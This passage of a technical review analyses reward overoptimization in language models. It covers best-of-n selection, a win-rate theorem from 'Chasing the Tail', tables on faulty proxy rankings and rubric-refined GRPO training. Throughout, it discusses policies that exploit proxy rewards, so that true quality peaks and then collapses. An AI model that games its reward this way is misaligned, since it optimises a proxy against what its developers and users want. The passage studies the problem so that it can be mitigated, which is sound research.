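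For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward under best-of-n and 99.1 percent under exponential weighting. If extreme scores had often distorted the weighted policy, its peaks would probably have followed a less regular pattern. However, these fits do not show whether the two methods' peaks were equally high or how far gold reward fell afterwards. Aouad and colleagues also examined the gold scores for four prompts, and all four distributions had their longer tail on the low side. This is the opposite of what the outlier explanation requires, but the scores came from the gold model, not from a proxy.

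Selection can also be softened, so that high-scoring responses are more likely to be chosen but not certain to be. The choice then depends again on the size of the scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this with models that control robots, choosing among 75 candidate actions. No single degree of softening worked best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations under every kind of scoring error, so softening helped only modestly.

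Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect true reward to rise and then fall as n grows. They convert proxy scores to a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which doesn't change which response best-of-n selects because it preserves the order. They conclude that true reward either changes in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point. They state this theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too general, because the curve can have several turning points if true reward rises and falls several times along the proxy's ranking. The result does hold when true reward rises along the ranking up to some point and falls after it, and this doesn't require any extreme scores.

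### Two meanings of "tail"

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, trace overoptimization to errors in the "high-reward tail", by which they mean the top-ranked responses. This is different from the outlier explanation, despite the similar wording. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, "heavy tail" refers to the size of the scores.

A response can rank near the top without having an extreme score. If scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, for example, even the top tenth of responses have scores no higher than 1. A sigmoid can turn a heavy tail of scores into a bounded one without changing which responses are in the top tenth. Gao and colleagues use similarly ambiguous language when they attribute most of the decline to "extremal Goodhart". They mean that optimization produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and such responses need not have extreme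 scores.

### The theorem in *Chasing the Tail*

Zhang and colleagues measure a response's quality by the share of base-policy responses that are worse. Quality is therefore uniform between 0 and 1 for base-policy responses, and a policy's average quality is its win rate over the base policy. They assume that the proxy score is a function of quality and is also uniform between 0 and 1, like the quantile rewards of Matrenok and colleagues, so extreme scores are impossible.

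The KL divergence of the optimal policy then depends only on β, because every proxy allowed by the assumptions has the same distribution of scores. Writing q(u) for the quality of a response with proxy score u, the policy's win rate is

W = ∫ q(u) exp(u/β) du / [β(exp(1/β) − 1)],

with the integral running from 0 to 1. As β shrinks, the exponential weight concentrates on the highest proxy scores. At β = 0.037, for example, about 93 percent of the policy's responses come from the proxy's top tenth. What the proxy does with the remaining nine tenths then hardly matters.

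The table applies the formula to a correct ranking and to three faulty ones. The first faulty ranking reverses the order of the best tenth of responses. The second keeps the best tenth in the correct order and reverses everything below it. Zhang and colleagues analyze errors of both kinds. The last column adds a more severe error, in which the proxy moves the worst tenth of responses to the top and otherwise leaves the order intact.

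| β | KL divergence (nats) | Correct | Best tenth reversed | Lower nine tenths reversed | Worst tenth moved to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 0.037 | 2.3 | 0.96 | 0.925 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Approaching 0 | Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

When the proxy ranks the best tenth of responses in reverse order, the win rate peaks near 0.925 and then falls toward 0.90 as the penalty weakens. This is strictly overoptimization, because the proxy reward keeps rising, but it is very mild. The policy ends up producing the worst responses of the best tenth, which still beat 90 percent of the base policy's responses. If the proxy reverses the best fraction c, the win rate approaches 1 − c, so the final policy does worse than the base policy only if more than half of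 all responses are reversed.

Confusion among good responses therefore can't explain a collapse to near zero, such as the raw-score policy's collapse in Fu and colleagues' PPO experiments or the 1.7 percent accuracy on BigBench-Hard. Such a collapse requires poor responses to have the top scores. In the last column, the win rate rises slightly above 0.5 and then drops to about 0.1, even though no score exceeds 1. Errors among the top-ranked responses can explain both this case and the milder one, but the two cases need different remedies.

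With a reward ceiling of 0.9, the whole top tenth gets the same reward, so the policy eventually samples from it evenly. If the reward model ranked the best tenth of responses in reverse order, the ceiling raises the final win rate from 0.90 to 0.95. If the top tenth consists of the worst responses, the ceiling does not help, and the win rate settles at 0.05. Lowering the ceiling to 0.5 raises the win rate in this second case to 0.65, because most of the responses tied for the highest reward are then good. A low ceiling therefore prevents a collapse only when good responses greatly outnumber the bad ones that share the maximum reward.

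Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward model guides training well if it ranks the best responses correctly, even if it gets the rest wrong. But the ranking of the best responses matters more than the rest only when optimization moves the policy far enough from the base policy. Below about 2.4 nats, reversing the ranking of the lower nine tenths of responses does more damage than reversing that of the best tenth, and at 0.23 nats it leaves the policy worse than the base policy.

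The theorem assumes that proxy reward is a function of gold reward, so two equally good responses to a prompt always get the same proxy score. It therefore doesn't cover a bonus for lists, a bonus for length, or random noise. The formula extends to such errors if q(u) stands for the average quality of all responses with proxy score u. A bonus for lists then lowers q(u) near the top if it fills the highest ranks with mediocre lists. In this more general form, the theorem shows that errors at the top of the ranking reduce quality the most under strong optimization, but a bias that affects responses of every quality may still cause those errors.

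### Training with better rubrics

Zhang and colleagues tested their conclusion with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for judging responses to a given prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked which criteria each response met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met, so it lay between 0 and 1. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on general, medical and financial prompts, and GPT-4.1 compared the resulting responses with those from Qwen3-8B, the stronger version of the same model.

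GPT-4.1 refined a rubric by comparing two responses and adding or rewriting criteria to distinguish them. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot near the brain, and both scored 18 out of 20. Among other changes, the refined rubric included urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and the answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

The main comparison was between pairs of "good" responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and pairs of "great" responses from the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most elaborate version used four pairs drawn from the responses of 16 leading models. The table gives, in percent, the rubrics' accuracy at predicting GPT-4.1's preferences, followed by the trained policies' win rates over Qwen3-8B.

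| Rubric | Accuracy, high-reward pairs | Accuracy, low-reward pairs | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3 | 66.2 | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| One good pair | 42.2 | 67.9 | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| One great pair | 45.8 | 66.7 | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2 | 68.9 | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9 | 69.8 | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

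In longer training runs on the health and finance prompts, policies trained with the initial rubrics or with rubrics refined on a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly, both in win rate and on benchmarks with expert-written criteria. Policies trained with rubrics refined on four diverse pairs declined much later. These runs extend the best-of-n finding to reinforcement learning. The policies overoptimized even though the reward had a strict upper limit and GRPO had no critic, and better criteria delayed the decline without changing that limit.

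It is less clear that accuracy at the top of the ranking made the difference. From the initial rubrics to the most elaborate ones, accuracy rose by 7.6 points on high-reward pairs and 3.6 points on low-reward pairs, so the refined rubrics may simply have been better overall. The four great pairs from a single model also gave slightly higher accuracy on high-reward pairs than the diverse ones, but lower win rates in every domain. With 1,000 prompts, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

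Comparing one good pair with one great pair is more informative. The great pair led to higher accuracy on high-reward pairs, lower accuracy on low-reward pairs, and policies that won more often in all three domains. Zhang and colleagues' account predicts this pattern, although accuracy on low-reward pairs was only 1.2 points lower.

The accuracy figures also count ties as errors, so an accuracy of 40.3 percent doesn't mean that the initial rubrics usually scored the worse response higher. If 30 percent of the pairs tied, for example, the rubrics would have ranked about 58 percent of the rest correctly. Ties are especially likely between two strong responses that both meet every basic criterion, and a more detailed rubric can raise accuracy just by breaking these ties.

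In training, a tie gives the policy no reason to favour either response, while a wrong preference pushes it toward the worse one. If refinement mostly broke ties, it gave the policy more to learn from without removing the errors that cause a decline. Viswanathan and colleagues improved their policies by deliberately creating ties, so having fewer ties is not an advantage in itself. Reporting wrong preferences and ties separately would show which the refined rubrics reduced.

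Training on strong responses alone did not improve an ordinary reward model. In a separate experiment on the health prompts, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on preferences between responses. The policy's win rate was 26.8 percent when those responses came from the policy's own starting model and 22.4 percent when they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using both raised the win rate to 30.7 percent but left the medical benchmark score almost unchanged. They suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features of the stronger model's answers.

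The high-reward pairs also came from a different source than the responses that cause a collapse. Zhang and colleagues took them from Qwen3-8B and the low-reward pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base, so the two groups differ in which model wrote them, not in how highly the rubrics scored them. Accuracy on competent answers from Qwen3-8B measures how well a rubric separates good responses from better ones, but it provides little evidence about bad responses that a policy discovers late in training and that the rubric scores near 1. The theorem's arithmetic implies that only such responses can bring the win rate close to zero.
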